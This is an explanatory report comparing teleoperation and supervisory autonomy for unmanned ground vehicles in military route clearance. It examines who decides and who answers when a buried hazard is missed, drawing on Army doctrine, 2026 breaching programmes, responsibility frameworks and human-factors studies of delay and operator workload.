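# Teleoperated and supervised unmanned ground vehicles in route clearance, and who answers for a missed hazard

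## Route clearance and the two ways of controlling the vehicle

Route clearance is the military work of finding, confirming and removing explosive hazards along a road so that traffic can pass. The hazards include mines and improvised explosive devices (IEDs), which are homemade bombs that fighters bury in the road or hide in culverts, and sometimes set off from a distance through a wire. Soldiers do this work on foot and from armoured vehicles. An unmanned ground vehicle (UGV), a land vehicle that carries no crew, lets them do part of it from further away.

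There are two main ways to control the vehicle. In teleoperation, a remote operator commands every movement. In supervisory autonomy, software steers the vehicle and interprets its sensors while a human supervisor monitors it and can step in. With either method, nobody is in the vehicle if a mine explodes under it. The methods differ in whether a person or software makes the small decisions along the route, which matters when a truck later hits a mine that the vehicle had already passed.

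### From search to open road

*FM 3-34.22* (2009), a US Army field manual on engineer operations, describes route clearance as a chain of tasks that runs from detecting hazards to removing them. The stated purpose of clearance is to let an operation continue "with reduced risk", which does not guarantee that the road is safe.

The search begins with staff officers working out on paper what the road normally looks like, because a departure from normal is often the first clue. *Soldiers clear roads of explosives in Afghanistan* (Hernandez Fonte, 2010) follows an American clearance company near Kandahar whose platoon sergeant called "change detection" the unit's biggest indicator. After ten months in the country, his soldiers noticed slight changes beside the road and went to look. The detection team also uses instruments to scan and sweep the shoulders and median for hazards. Where the Kandahar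 vehicles could not go, soldiers crossed the fields with a metal detector and a wire detector.

The team then pinpoints the suspicious spot and investigates it from a distance, for instance with a mine-protected vehicle, to confirm whether it is a hazard. If it is, the soldiers mark and report it, and on order they neutralise or remove it. Making a device safe without exploding it requires bomb disposal specialists. The Kandahar company normally blew up its finds where they lay.

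The last step is the clearance declaration, a named person's decision that traffic may use the route. The search team supplies the evidence, but the commander accepts the risk. *Route and Area Clearance*, a chapter of an older US Army manual, has the commander's staff track each route's status as red, amber or green, based on the latest intelligence and the time since the last clearance. This status soon goes out of date. Unless troops secure the road and keep it under continuous surveillance, *FM 3-34.22* requires the next team to treat it as uncleared.

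A declaration that a route is clear can cover ground that nobody searched. In what the Army calls combat clearance, the team searches only the sections that staff officers consider dangerous, and the whole route then counts as clear. The commander accepts a "moderate risk" that the officers overlooked a dangerous section.

Clearance speeds vary widely. A first clearance, in which bulldozers strip away vegetation and rubble that could hide a bomb, advances 1 to 10 kilometres a day. Later sweeps of a two-way route typically cover 255 kilometres a day. According to the older manual, a deliberate sweep, with the search team on foot, covers 80 to 100 metres an hour. A hasty sweep, which suits armoured or mechanised teams, moves at about 3 to 5 kilometres an hour and relies mainly on eyesight and thermal sights.

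It is hard to say how well this works. Hernandez Fonte says the Kandahar company found 78 percent of devices before they went off, but the counts in the same article (more than 90 found, 14 detonated) give about 87 percent. Neither figure includes bombs that the patrol drove past without setting off.

### Breaching and humanitarian demining

Route clearance does not fit well into either of the two kinds of mine clearance, military and humanitarian, described on the United Nations Mine Action Service web page *5 Pillars of Mine Action*. The page gives the aim of military clearance as breaching minefields, "not to clear them". *Dual use security robotics*, by De Cubber, Le Flécher and colleagues, similarly describes military demining as having to be quick and tolerating some error, while humanitarian demining can be slower but should remove nearly everything.

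Breaching means forcing a lane through a minefield or other obstacle quickly, often under fire. One force suppresses the enemy, a second opens and marks the lane, and a third attacks through it. The force that opens the lane can expect enemy artillery fire within minutes, and commanders plan for losing half of their breaching equipment in close combat. They accept a good deal of error in clearing the lane because a mine left in it may kill a crew, but halting in front of the obstacle may kill many more people.

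Route clearance teams usually don't work under fire, although they plan for it. *Defeat Explosive Hazards*, from the US Department of Defense, says that route clearance accompanies movement, while breaching accompanies manoeuvre. The Army's stated aim is to eliminate every hazard along the route, which resembles the aim of humanitarian demining, but the teams still work to a military timetable and take military shortcuts.

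Humanitarian deminers prepare land for civilians, and UNMAS expects them to make all reasonable efforts to find every hazard before anyone declares the land safe. Clearance standards still allow for some hazards to remain. The United Nations once set a standard of 99.6 percent. Trevelyan (2000), in *Quality Standards for Demining*, found little intellectual foundation for a replacement and asked how anyone could measure the quality that deminers actually achieve. The current international definition, quoted in the *IED Clearance Good Practice Guide* from the Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining (GICHD), covers all explosive ordnance in a specified area "to a specified depth or other agreed parameters", so a mine below the agreed depth can remain after a clearance that met its terms. GICHD's *Risk Assessment and Risk Management of Mined Areas* also accepts that land users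 face some residual risk, the chance that hazards remain after deminers have cleared the land properly.

Humanitarian practice is stricter about documentation. In its guide to road clearance, GICHD (2008) asks demining organisations to document every decision carefully, including any decision to release a stretch of road without clearing it. After an accident, these records at least show who made each decision.

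### A vehicle approaches disturbed soil

A UGV moving at walking pace along a dirt road may approach a patch of soil that is looser and darker than the rest. The old tyre tracks break off at the edge of the patch. The US Army's *FM 3-19.4* lists fresh fill, road patches and disturbed tyre tracks among the possible signs of a mine.

Under teleoperation, nobody investigates the patch of soil until the operator notices it on her screen. She then stops the vehicle, turns the camera, brings the detector over the soil and decides from what she sees and hears whether to report a hazard. Detection software may sound an alarm, but the vehicle goes only where she sends it. *Robotic Supervised Autonomy* (Li, 2019) calls this control at the micro level.

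Under supervisory autonomy, the software processes the patch first. It compares the sensor signal with an alarm threshold, the signal strength at which it reports a hazard. Above the threshold, the vehicle halts and may send a take-over request, a message that asks the supervisor to decide or to take control. Below it, the vehicle drives on. The supervisor can stop it at any moment, provided that she is looking at the right picture and finds the patch suspicious herself. (To say that the vehicle "decides" means only that its software selects the next action.)

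The two methods differ most clearly when the person does nothing. A teleoperated vehicle stays stopped in front of a hazardous patch of ground until its operator sends a command. She can still overlook the hazard and drive over it, but only by commanding the vehicle to go there. A supervised vehicle drives across unless its supervisor intervenes, and the map then shows that ground as searched. Whoever set the alarm threshold, perhaps months earlier and in another country, also contributed to that outcome.

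Many systems fall between these two. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), a paper on military robots, notes that the literature generally treats autonomy as a spectrum. Shared control is near the teleoperation end, and *Model-Augmented Haptic Telemanipulation* describes it as continuous human input that the robot checks, augments or translates. On the dirt road, this could mean a vehicle that follows the operator's steering but blocks a command to drive onto a spot where the detector has just sounded. Supervisory control is further along. *A Collaborative Approach for Surface Inspection Using Aerial Robots and Computer Vision* adopts a definition in which a person delegates tasks intermittently and the robot runs its own control loop in between. *Task-Level Authoring for Remote Robot Teleoperation* places the Mars rovers, whose operators program a full day of autonomous work at a time, at the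 far end of its continuum.

Other researchers have divided the range into levels. Sheridan and Verplank's scale, which *Ethics of Autonomous Collective Decision-Making* summarises, has ten, from a machine that does as the human requires to one that makes all the decisions. Li divides supervised autonomy alone into four levels. At the lowest, a person sets a goal and the robot adjusts only its own state. At the second, the robot performs simple tasks under continuous supervision, and at the third it performs specialist tasks under the same supervision. At the highest, it no longer needs intensive supervision and consults a human expert when the system calculates that it should.

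At that highest level, if a search vehicle's software shows the supervisor only the patches of soil it rates as doubtful, a human may never see a patch that it wrongly rates as ordinary.

### Two meanings of "in the loop"

Teleoperation is often called "human in the loop", and supervisory autonomy "human on the loop". *Humanwashing* (2026) illustrates the first phrase with a diagram by the engineer Thomas Sheridan. A sensor feeds a controller, the controller drives an actuator, and the sensor detects the actuator's effect. A person placed in that circuit is literally in the loop. Remote driving fits the diagram well because the operator sees the vehicle drift left, steers right and sees the correction.

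*Humanwashing* then argues that the metaphor fails for decision systems because they lack the return path. The objection has some merit in route clearance. Steering has a return path, but wrongly judging a patch of soil to be harmless usually produces no feedback until something heavy enough drives over the mine.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, also find the terms ambiguous and propose a causal test. A human is in the loop if the output needs her contribution. She is on the loop if she stands outside the main causal chain but can prevent or change the output. The test gives the expected answer for the disturbed soil, but it also places a supervisor who responds to a take-over request in the loop for that single decision.

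Weapons policy uses the same terms differently. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) defines a "human in the loop" weapon as one that engages only targets that a human operator has selected. A fire-and-forget missile guides itself after launch but still qualifies, because a person chose the target. The US directive on autonomous weapons leaves out unarmed platforms. By analogy, though, a UGV that drove and searched by itself but waited for a person to approve each demolition would count as "in the loop", even though software had decided where the hazards were.

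The phrase "human in the loop" also causes confusion in weapons policy. In 2022, Gregory Allen noted in CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* that the phrase had never appeared in Defense Department policy, although senior officers believed the policy required a human in the loop. For a vehicle used mainly for searching, the useful meaning concerns control. A person in the loop remotely controls every movement, while a person on the loop monitors the vehicle as it decides and acts, and can intervene.

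### Four senses of responsibility

A corporal in the Kandahar company told Hernandez Fonte, "We are basically responsible for everyone going down the route." He presumably meant that his patrol had a duty to those people. If a truck had hit a bomb behind the patrol, an investigator, the driver's family and a court might each have asked whether he was responsible, and each would have meant something different by the word.

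The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made the point in 1968 with a story about a drunken sea captain, which Johnson retells in *Responsibility*, an encyclopedia entry. The captain was responsible for his passengers' safety, which was a duty. His drinking made him responsible for the loss of the ship, as its cause, though he maintained that the storms were responsible. The courts held him responsible in law, and he remained morally responsible for the deaths. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, build their framework on Hart's distinctions. Here are their four senses, applied to a mine that a supervised vehicle drove over without reporting it:

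| Sense | Question | The missed mine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Causal | What contributed to the miss? | The weak signal, the alarm threshold, the supervisor who let the vehicle continue |
| Role | Whose job was it to prevent the miss? | Perhaps the supervisor's, the engineers' who tested the threshold, the commander's |
| Moral | Who deserves blame? | Anyone who had a real choice, could have foreseen the harm and fell short of proper care |
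| Legal liability | Who must pay compensation or accept punishment? | A person or an institution, depending on the law |

For Porter and colleagues, a cause is any necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the result. The threshold is a cause if a lower setting would have turned the same weak signal into an alarm. The supervisor's inaction is also a cause if she could have stopped the vehicle. Identifying these causes does not settle who deserves blame. In Johnson's example, a driver who runs a stop sign because of a heart attack causes an accident but may not be at fault for it. Software can also be a cause, but in Porter and colleagues' framework it can only have tasks and cannot owe a duty, deserve blame or be liable.

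Duties exist before anything goes wrong. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a paper on military teams of humans and AI, puts the role question this way: whose duty was it, or is it, to do something about this? Porter and colleagues add that a duty should be clear, suited to its context, achievable and free of conflict with the person's other duties. They give the example of expecting a person to take over an autonomous vehicle instantly, which is not achievable. A duty to spot every patch of loose soil on a video feed might also be unachievable.

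Porter and colleagues treat causing the harm as a necessary condition of liability, whereas *What's my role?* (2024) notes that a party can be vicariously responsible for harm without having helped cause it, as when an employer pays for an employee's negligence. The two positions are probably compatible, because somebody must have caused the harm, but it need not be the party who pays.

Anyone who wants to assign responsibility for a miss, in any of these senses, has to start by finding out who decided that the ground was safe. With a teleoperated vehicle, there is at least an operator's command to look for, but with a supervised one there may be only a signal that fell below a threshold, a supervisor who saw no reason to intervene and a commander who opened the road.

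## Deciding which tasks the human keeps

A vehicle rarely runs under one method for a whole road. It may follow a planned path by itself while a soldier in the vehicle behind studies the radar display, or a soldier may steer it while software searches the radar signal for mines. Who decided that the ground was safe therefore depends on whether a soldier or software did each task.

Route clearance involves six tasks, each done by a person or by software: driving the vehicle along the road, sensing the ground with cameras, radar or a metal detector, flagging spots that might hold a hazard, confirming whether they do, removing what is there, and declaring the road clear. Engineers have automated these tasks at different times and often in separate programmes, so the split between human and software varies from one vehicle to the next.

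### Four stages inside each task

Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale puts a whole system at a single point between manual and automatic, so it can't represent a system that automates some tasks more than others. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each stage has its own level of automation, so a system can gather and analyse data without human help and still leave the decision to a person.

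They meant the model as a design tool. A designer picks a level of automation for each stage and judges the choice mainly by its effect on the person's performance, then by how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong action would be. They argue that automation changes a person's work rather than simply taking some of it away; a soldier who no longer steers, for example, has to watch instead.

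In the loose-soil example, the radar passes over the patch and records the reflections (acquisition). Software compares them with the patterns that buried objects usually produce and calculates a score (analysis). The score either exceeds the alarm threshold or doesn't (decision), and the vehicle halts or keeps moving (action).

Detection software leaves the decision to the soldier, as people often say it does, only if she sees the radar picture for every metre of road and can flag a spot that the software scored low. A designer can move that decision to the software just by changing the display to show only the alarms.

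The model fits steering in route clearance less neatly. Steering is an action, but it also determines which ground the detector passes over, so a driving decision is partly a search decision. The engineers of an early remotely controlled mine-detection vehicle had to account for this in their design.

### Vehicles built for clearing roads

Route clearance teams use a vehicle called the Husky to carry a mine detector along a road. *Robotic Mounted Detection System* (Hutchison, Klager and colleagues, 2010) describes a US government programme to control a Husky from another vehicle. The operator has a steering wheel, a computer display and a video feed. She can drive the Husky directly or hand over parts of the driving, for example by setting cruise control or giving the vehicle a series of waypoints to follow. She can also enter waypoints on the live video. While it follows waypoints, the Husky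 can adjust its speed to stay at a set distance from the control vehicle. A laser sensor scans for obstacles that could damage the mine detector and helps to hold the detector at the best angle to the ground.

The engineers did not give the Husky the automatic obstacle avoidance that most self-driving vehicles have, so the operator makes any decision to leave the path. Hutchison and colleagues explain that a vehicle that altered its own path would work against the purpose of route clearance. Presumably this is because, if the Husky swerved around a rock, its detector would miss a strip of road that the trucks behind it would still use. When a positioning error shifts the waypoints sideways, the operator enters an offset to correct them.

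The Route Clearance and Interrogation System (RCIS) was meant for later tasks in the chain. "Interrogation" is the Army's word for investigating a suspicious spot. The Army wanted to convert its High Mobility Engineer Excavator, a fast digging machine, so that soldiers could dig up and classify deeply buried bombs without sitting in it. According to a notice reproduced in SAM Daily (2016), an operator in a mine-protected Buffalo vehicle would control the excavator wirelessly. A second type of RCIS would use the same technology on a mine-protected patrol vehicle.

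The programme moved slowly. *Army Ground Robotics*, a briefing by Berg, the officer in charge of the Army's large unmanned vehicles, dates the approved requirement to December 2012 and schedules a contract for late 2017, with an objective of 260 systems. Shephard Media's *QNA receives RCIS Type 1 robotics contract* reports that QinetiQ North America eventually won an $11.65 million contract for the excavator. It is unclear whether any of the 260 systems reached a clearance platoon, and the Army's 2026 announcements about robotic engineering concern other machines.

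The usual labels also explain little about how RCIS is controlled. Berg calls its control "semi-autonomous", while the 2016 notice describes an operator controlling it wirelessly. Both may be accurate, since software could, for example, coordinate the joints of the digging arm while the operator chooses where to dig. But neither description specifies who decides whether an object in the bucket is a bomb.

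A third vehicle could run under either method. Carnegie Mellon University's National Robotics Engineering Center (NREC) and the truck maker Oshkosh Defense adapted a self-driving cargo truck they had built for convoys to detect and clear explosives. According to NREC's *Autonomous Route Clearance*, the truck can drive itself on primitive roads in darkness, heavy dust, rain and snow, or an operator in another vehicle can drive it ahead of a convoy. NREC gives no figures for how many explosives the truck found, so the evidence covers only its driving.

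### Software that flags hazards

The Army has used automated hazard flagging without self-driving vehicles. Its C5ISR Center, a research centre for sensors and communications, developed aided target recognition, its term for software that picks out likely hazards in sensor data. According to the U.S. Army's *C5ISR Center modernizes Army's countermine mission at Sandhills Project*, the centre fielded the software in Iraq and Afghanistan, mainly against IEDs and together with ground-penetrating radar.

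The centre's newer project is the Ground-based Multi-Mission Payload, a set of sensors and AI software that engineers can mount on different vehicles. *Army researchers modernize breaching for ground platforms through AI-enabled explosive hazard detection* (Lafontaine, 2026) reports that they have fitted it to a crewed military vehicle, a robot dog and an eight-wheeled unmanned carrier. An AI model detects and classifies explosive hazards and reports them in real time on the team's shared map. The payload does the same work whether the vehicle has a soldier driving it, a remote operator or no driver.

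In June 2026 it was still a proof-of-concept prototype. The team had shown it at Fort Belvoir, Virginia, and planned to try it in other climates and on other soils. Lafontaine says the benefit is relief from tiring manual scanning, which lets soldiers attend to the wider tactical situation. That benefit is real, but a soldier who has stopped scanning the ground is less likely to notice what the model fails to report.

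The payload has an open design, and its technical lead, the physicist Kendall Johnson, says the Army can add algorithms from any source at any time. The same vehicle could therefore fail to report a buried mine that it would have reported a month earlier, and nobody could explain the difference without a record of which version was running.

The Army is also looking for standalone flagging software. In April 2026 it asked industry for algorithms that recognise explosive hazards and obstacles during breaching (DefenseScoop, 2026). It planned to test them in a laboratory against clutter such as frisbees, tyres and foliage. Such a test measures flagging alone, without the effects of vehicle speed, a crooked path or a tired supervisor.

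The Autonomous Breaching System uses detection algorithms to locate individual mines and then neutralises them. Richardson (2026), in *Autonomous Breaching System will surpass legacy systems to enhance breaching operations*, says that it could replace the Army's existing method, the line charge, which is a long explosive hose that a rocket pulls across a minefield. A line charge blasts a whole strip, so nobody has to locate each mine beforehand. Targeting individual mines saves explosive and time, but a mine that the software fails to detect stays in the ground, whereas a line charge might have destroyed it. Richardson reports no detection rates.

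In 2026, engineers from the Army, the Navy and Johns Hopkins APL, a university laboratory, worked on automating the clearance of unexploded ordnance with an existing Army robot programme.

### The 2026 push is for breaching

Most of the new American vehicles are for breaching. The best documented project is Sandhills, which the Army's 20th Engineer Brigade manages. War Room (2026), a US Army War College podcast, says it aims to breach modern obstacle belts with cheap, expendable robots. Biesecker, in *Interview with Col. Burges and Col. Monaghan*, dates its start to late 2022. Its first version produced the Lancer, a converted utility vehicle that the United States sent to Ukraine in 2025. The Lancer had no defence against drones. The brigade's sergeant major told Roaten, in *US Army to experiment with C-UAS for autonomous breaching vehicles*, that the engineers became convinced it needed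 one.

The second version is four Ford F-250 pickups with self-driving software from Forterra. Two of them carry a shotgun turret for shooting down drones. Soldiers tested the trucks at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, from 17 to 28 August 2026. Allums (2026) reports in *XVIII Airborne Corps Tests Emerging Autonomous Attritable Systems for Today's Battlefield* that the soldiers drew digital routes and dispatched the trucks to carry out the breach. The turrets fired only when a person authorised it.

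Other people and other machines looked for the mines. Software from the company Safe Pro flew on small drones, and Axios' *At Fort Bragg, a jam session for a "new era of warfare"* (2026) describes a crew from the company poring over aerial images and algorithms while, farther off, a truck put a line charge in place. So the truck drove itself and delivered the explosive, but a separate team did the searching. Allums reports that the trucks cleared the obstacles and gives no count of mines left in the lane. (He also calls the trucks "autonomous" in some sentences and "semi-autonomous" in others.)

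This was breaching, and success at it is weak evidence of how well a vehicle would clear a road. A breaching lane is short, and the charge does most of the clearing. On a road, the vehicle has to find a few hazards in many kilometres of mostly harmless ground and leave the road usable. The trucks also carried explosives, which raises the separate question of whether they count as weapons.

In July 2026 the Army chose Caterpillar, Forterra, IDV USA and Overland AI for a larger programme, the Engineer Autonomous Breaching Capability. According to John (2026), in *U.S. Army selects four contractors for Engineer Autonomous Breaching Capability*, their robots are to breach minefields under enemy fire, with "beyond-line-of-sight autonomous control". An Army unit will assess them in early 2027, before the Army decides on production. Officials had not decided whether to narrow the field, according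 to Breaking Defense's *Army selects four companies for new autonomous breaching program* (2026). Forterra (2026) says that its system will cover reconnaissance, clearance, marking, and "proofing", or checking the lane after clearing it. Software may therefore both clear a lane and check the result, and if it uses the same sensors for both, the check could repeat the original mistake.

On 1 October 2026 Acting Army Secretary Adam Telle signed a memo directing the Army's acquisition chief to prioritise buying and fielding several kinds of autonomous systems no later than fiscal 2028, which ends in September 2028. Military Times' *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (2026) lists breaching systems among them, but not route clearance. The Army must also work out how to reorganise engineer units, among others, around the new machines. Two weeks later the Army's acting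 chief of staff announced that V Corps would experiment with an autonomous breaching company, as MeriTalk's *Army Taps Futures Command for Autonomy Overhaul, Plans Corps-Level Testing* (2026) reports.

The Army's autonomy office still lists clearing routes and identifying mines among the jobs for robotic scouts (Gibbs and Keller, *CPE Mission Autonomy Overview*, 2026). But the deadline is for breaching, probably because crewed breaching is so deadly. The Army assumes it could lose half of the forces assigned to a deliberate breach (Sampson, *The US Army goes into the breach*, 2026).

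### Who decides and who answers

The table shows each method used alone. "Answers" means the person must explain the decision and bear its consequences within the military. The entries follow from the definitions of the two methods and from US clearance doctrine, and a particular army might divide the work differently.

| Task | Teleoperation: who decides | Teleoperation: who answers | Supervisory autonomy: who decides | Supervisory autonomy: who answers |
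| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Driving | Operator, command by command | Operator | Supervisor approves the route; software steers | Supervisor for the route; whoever approved the software for the steering |
| Sensing | Operator aims the detector and sets its speed over the ground | Operator | Software does, within limits that engineers set | Whoever approved the limits |
| Flagging | Operator, sometimes after an alarm | Operator; whoever set the threshold, if she relied on alarms | Software, at a threshold that a person chose | Whoever approved the threshold; supervisor for signs she could see |
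| Confirming | Operator, after a closer look | Operator and patrol leader | Supervisor, after a take-over request | Supervisor and patrol leader |
| Removing | Patrol leader or bomb disposal specialist | The same person | The same, unless software selects the target | The same; whoever allowed software to select targets |
| Declaring clear | Commander | Commander | Commander | Commander |

The last row doesn't change, since none of these programmes gives software the authority to open a road, but the commander has different evidence for that decision. Under teleoperation, she can ask what the operator saw at a particular culvert. Under supervisory autonomy, the supervisor may never have looked at that culvert, so the commander relies on a threshold that she didn't choose and may not know.

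The flagging row is the hardest to fill in. Whoever approved the threshold may be an acquisition official who left the post years ago, and the Army could identify that person only if it kept good records. The row is easier to fill in if a unit can adjust the threshold in the field and records each change.

### Automating the driving or automating the search

Two mixed arrangements sound alike, since each gives half of the work to software. They fail differently.

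Suppose first that software drives and a person searches. The vehicle follows its waypoints while a soldier watches the video and the radar picture and decides what to flag. She sees all the ground, at least in principle, and can use what she knows about the area. But the vehicle sets the pace, so if she looks away for five seconds, no one checks the ground it covers in that time unless she stops it and goes back. If she misses a hazard, she has usually failed to notice something on the screen, and a recording can show that it was there.

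Now suppose that a person drives and software searches, as with a crewed vehicle that carries the AI payload. The driver decides how fast to go and when to stop. She may spot disturbed soil, but she is concentrating on steering and expects an alarm if anything is buried. If a mine's signal is too weak to reach the software's alarm threshold, she gets no warning and drives on. Her steering command takes the vehicle over the mine, although she never judged the ground to be safe. An investigator who found only that command would blame her steering rather than the software's failure to raise an alarm.

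Either arrangement can also leave a gap in coverage. If a vehicle with a three-metre-wide detector drifts one metre to the left, it leaves a one-metre strip on the right unsearched. The cause may be a positioning error if software is steering, or a swerve to avoid a pothole if a person is. In both cases, even a good detector with a skilled person watching it would miss a mine in that strip, because the detector never passed over it.

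Automatic driving along a fixed path takes less away from the human than automatic flagging does. A machine can hold a line steadily, and it is fairly easy to check afterwards where the vehicle went. Automatic flagging takes over the judgement that everyone behind the vehicle depends on, and a mistake may stay hidden until a truck hits a mine. Automatic flagging may still be the better choice where software detects more than people do, but showing this requires evidence from the same kind of road, and the 2026 announcements don't provide any.

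### Grounds for choosing

The radio link often limits which tasks the human can keep. A remote driver must constantly receive live video and send commands. A supervisor can manage with less communication, which makes jamming a strong argument for autonomy. Gibbs and Keller name spectrum, bandwidth and electronic warfare among the Army's key challenges. When the link fails, a teleoperated vehicle stops and so does the work. A supervised vehicle could continue, but with nobody able to intervene, it would no longer be supervised. The cautious rule is to halt it as well, which gives up much of the advantage of autonomy. A compromise would be to let it continue and record everything, but count the ground as unsearched until a person has reviewed the recording.

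Sweep speed matters mostly for deciding who flags possible hazards. A hasty sweep at 4 kilometres an hour takes about nine seconds to cover 10 metres of road, long enough for a person to study a suspicious patch. If the later sweeps cover 255 kilometres in a 12-hour day, they would average about 21 kilometres an hour and cross 10 metres in 1.7 seconds. At that speed, either software does most of the flagging or people catch only the obvious signs. A deliberate sweep moves at 100 metres an hour or less, so there is little reason to take the decision away from the soldier.

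Terrain affects driving and searching separately. In Berg's briefing, self-driving supply trucks appear to be required to handle ordinary roads by day and night, with unimproved roads, heavy rain and navigation without GPS as stretch goals. NREC's truck was supposed to manage primitive roads and snow. But a vehicle that drives well on a muddy track may still search it badly, because wet soil and vegetation change what the sensors record. A unit needs test results for both tasks on the kind of ground it will face.

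The usual argument for supervision is that it requires fewer crew. Two retired soldiers, Dave Rowland and Brian Hester, argue that a brigade can't use large numbers of unmanned vehicles if each one needs a soldier controlling it continuously. Military Times' *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (2026) summarises their case and their caution that most Ukrainian ground vehicles remain remotely operated or have only limited autonomy. It also describes an Army simulation in which 13 soldiers ran a crewed control vehicle, two robotic combat vehicles, an aircraft and some launched drones. Their reported workload stayed stable as the missions grew more complex. That is encouraging, though 13 people is not a small crew for such a formation, and its mission was not mine clearance. The remotely controlled Husky doesn't reduce the crew either, because it only moves the driver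 to a safer seat.

The time available limits how many false alarms a team can accept. Suppose the software raises one false alarm per kilometre and each takes 10 minutes to confirm. Checking the false alarms on a 50-kilometre route then takes more than eight hours. A team with a day to spare can accept that delay, but a team that must open the road by noon will want to raise the alarm threshold. Raising it saves hours but lets more weak signals from real mines go unreported. The commander who accepts the risk on the road should be the one who approves the change, and the record should show the new threshold and the stretch of road where the team used it.

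## Driving and searching by remote control

A soldier who teleoperates a search vehicle works from a screen and may have to steer and look for hazards at the same time. Cameras and detectors on the vehicle send her data over a radio link. She interprets the data and sends back a command, then repeats the process as the vehicle moves and the picture changes.

### What the screen leaves out

A camera usually shows less of the scene than a driver sees by looking around from the cab. Cybernet, an engineering company, tracked drivers' eye movements on board a vehicle and at the controls of a UGV. The narrower view made it harder for the remote drivers to form an overall picture of their surroundings, so they drove more reactively. This is weak evidence, because it comes from a contractor's short account of its own work. But the soldiers near Kandahar found bombs by noticing slight changes beside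 the road, and a camera that points along the track may not show the roadside at all.

Objects also leave the camera's view too early. In *Shared Understanding for Collaborative Control*, Bruemmer, Few and colleagues (2005) describe a robot approaching a doorway whose frame disappears from the video well before the robot reaches it. The operator, already looking into the next room, may believe the robot is through. On a road, a patch of loose soil can slip off the bottom of the screen while it is still in front of the wheels, and the operator then has to remember where it is.

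According to *PATH*, a study of off-road teleoperation (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), remote drivers also judge depth less well and lose the sense of balance and the vibrations that help a driver in the cab react by instinct. Poor depth perception could make a shallow hollow over a filled-in hole look like a dark stain. The loss of feel probably matters more for driving than for searching, because by the time a driver in the cab might notice the wheels sinking into freshly dug earth, she would already be on top of anything buried there.

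Video also needs a lot of radio capacity. In one of their experiments, Bruemmer and colleagues replaced the video with a three-dimensional map that the robot built from laser scans as it moved. The video alone took 3 million bits per second, while the whole interface with the map took 64,000. Sixty-four visitors to a science museum each had three minutes to explore a maze with the robot, half using the video and half using the map. Both groups explored about the same amount, but the map group moved the joystick less and made fewer steering errors (11.0 on average, against 14.3).

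An operator can drive without video, at least indoors, but can't search a road that way. A laser map shows walls and obstacles, but it probably wouldn't show a thin wire or a change in the colour of the soil. If the radio link deteriorates during a search, the operator may be able to keep driving competently long after the picture has become too poor to search with, and a record of the vehicle's path would look normal.

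### Two seconds of travel before braking

Suppose the link adds 0.5 seconds of delay, counting the picture's trip to the operator and the command's trip back, and the operator needs 1.5 seconds to react once she has noticed something. The vehicle then keeps going for two seconds before it starts to brake. In that time, it travels 5.6 metres at 10 km/h and 11.1 metres at 20 km/h.

The vehicle also needs room to stop. Its braking distance is the speed squared, divided by twice the deceleration. The table assumes a deceleration of 2.5 metres per second squared, which is fairly gentle braking for a dirt road.

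| Speed | Distance before braking begins | Braking distance | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 km/h | 2.8 m | 0.4 m | 3.2 m |
| 10 km/h | 5.6 m | 1.5 m | 7.1 m |
| 20 km/h | 11.1 m | 6.2 m | 17.3 m |

Whether the vehicle can stop in time depends on how far ahead its sensors reach. If disturbed soil becomes visible on the camera at 20 metres, the operator must notice it within about 4.6 seconds at 10 km/h, or within half a second at 20 km/h, to stop short of it.

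A metal detector, or a radar that points straight down, covers only the ground beneath it, so the vehicle must stop within the distance between the detector and the front wheels. If that distance is 2 metres, the operator must keep below about 3.3 km/h, which is near the bottom of the range for a hasty sweep. Eliminating the link delay would raise the limit only to 4.2 km/h, because most of the two seconds is the operator's reaction time. If software applied the brakes the instant the detector sounded, the limit would be about 11 km/h. This is a good argument for automating the stop command, even on a vehicle that a person otherwise controls completely.

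If the vehicle stops too late and rolls over a mine without setting it off, the operator can still report the alarm and warn the trucks behind, so a late stop does not in itself cause a miss. But the delay can lead the operator to mark the mine in the wrong place. If half of the delay is in the video, a vehicle moving at 20 km/h is 1.4 metres ahead of where the video shows it. The operator's mark on the map may be off by that much unless software matches each image to the position where the camera took it.

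Delay also makes the vehicle harder to steer, and a vehicle that strays from its path leaves ground unsearched. The tests in *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (2026) included lane changes on an outdoor road with a 5-degree sideways slope. At 1.2 metres per second (about 4 km/h) with half a second of delay, an operator without the paper's driving aid let the inner wheel cross the lane border by 15 centimetres. A search vehicle would need at least that much overlap between its detector's path and the edge of the lane. *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) reports that in simulated lane keeping from camera images, performance does not fall in proportion to the delay, so a crew can't assume that twice the delay means twice the drift.

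### Driving gets in the way of searching

The experiment closest to this work is a simulation by Chen, Durlach and colleagues (2008), in *Human-Robot Interaction In The Context Of Simulated Route Reconnaissance Missions*. Participants scouted routes and looked for targets using a teleoperated ground vehicle, a semi-autonomous ground vehicle and a semi-autonomous aircraft, each on its own and then all three together.

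Participants detected the fewest targets when they had only the teleoperated vehicle. Chen and colleagues think this was probably because remote driving is demanding. With all three vehicles, participants detected no more targets than with the aircraft or the semi-autonomous ground vehicle alone, and they were less likely to finish the mission in time.

The researchers also slowed the video's frame rate and added a 250-millisecond lag between the operator's command and the teleoperated vehicle's response. Neither change had a significant effect on target detection, although both affected how participants rated the system's usability. This fits the idea that attention is the bottleneck. Delay may still impair detection, because 250 milliseconds is only half the delay in the worked example and a small experiment can miss a real effect.

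Participants with better spatial ability detected more targets, so an army could probably gain something just by testing soldiers before it picks operators.

*The Effects On Operator Performance And Workload* (Joyner, 2006), a related simulator study that Chen also helped with, gives an idea of how large the loss can be. Participants played the gunner of an armoured vehicle and searched their own surroundings for targets. In some runs they also watched a UGV's video feed, managed a semi-autonomous UGV or teleoperated one somewhere else. They detected 13.6 targets on average when gunnery was their only job and 9.3 when they were also teleoperating, a drop of nearly a third and the lowest average of any condition. They also detected fewer of the robot's targets, 67.5 percent when they combined its mission with gunnery compared with 80.1 percent when they did nothing else.

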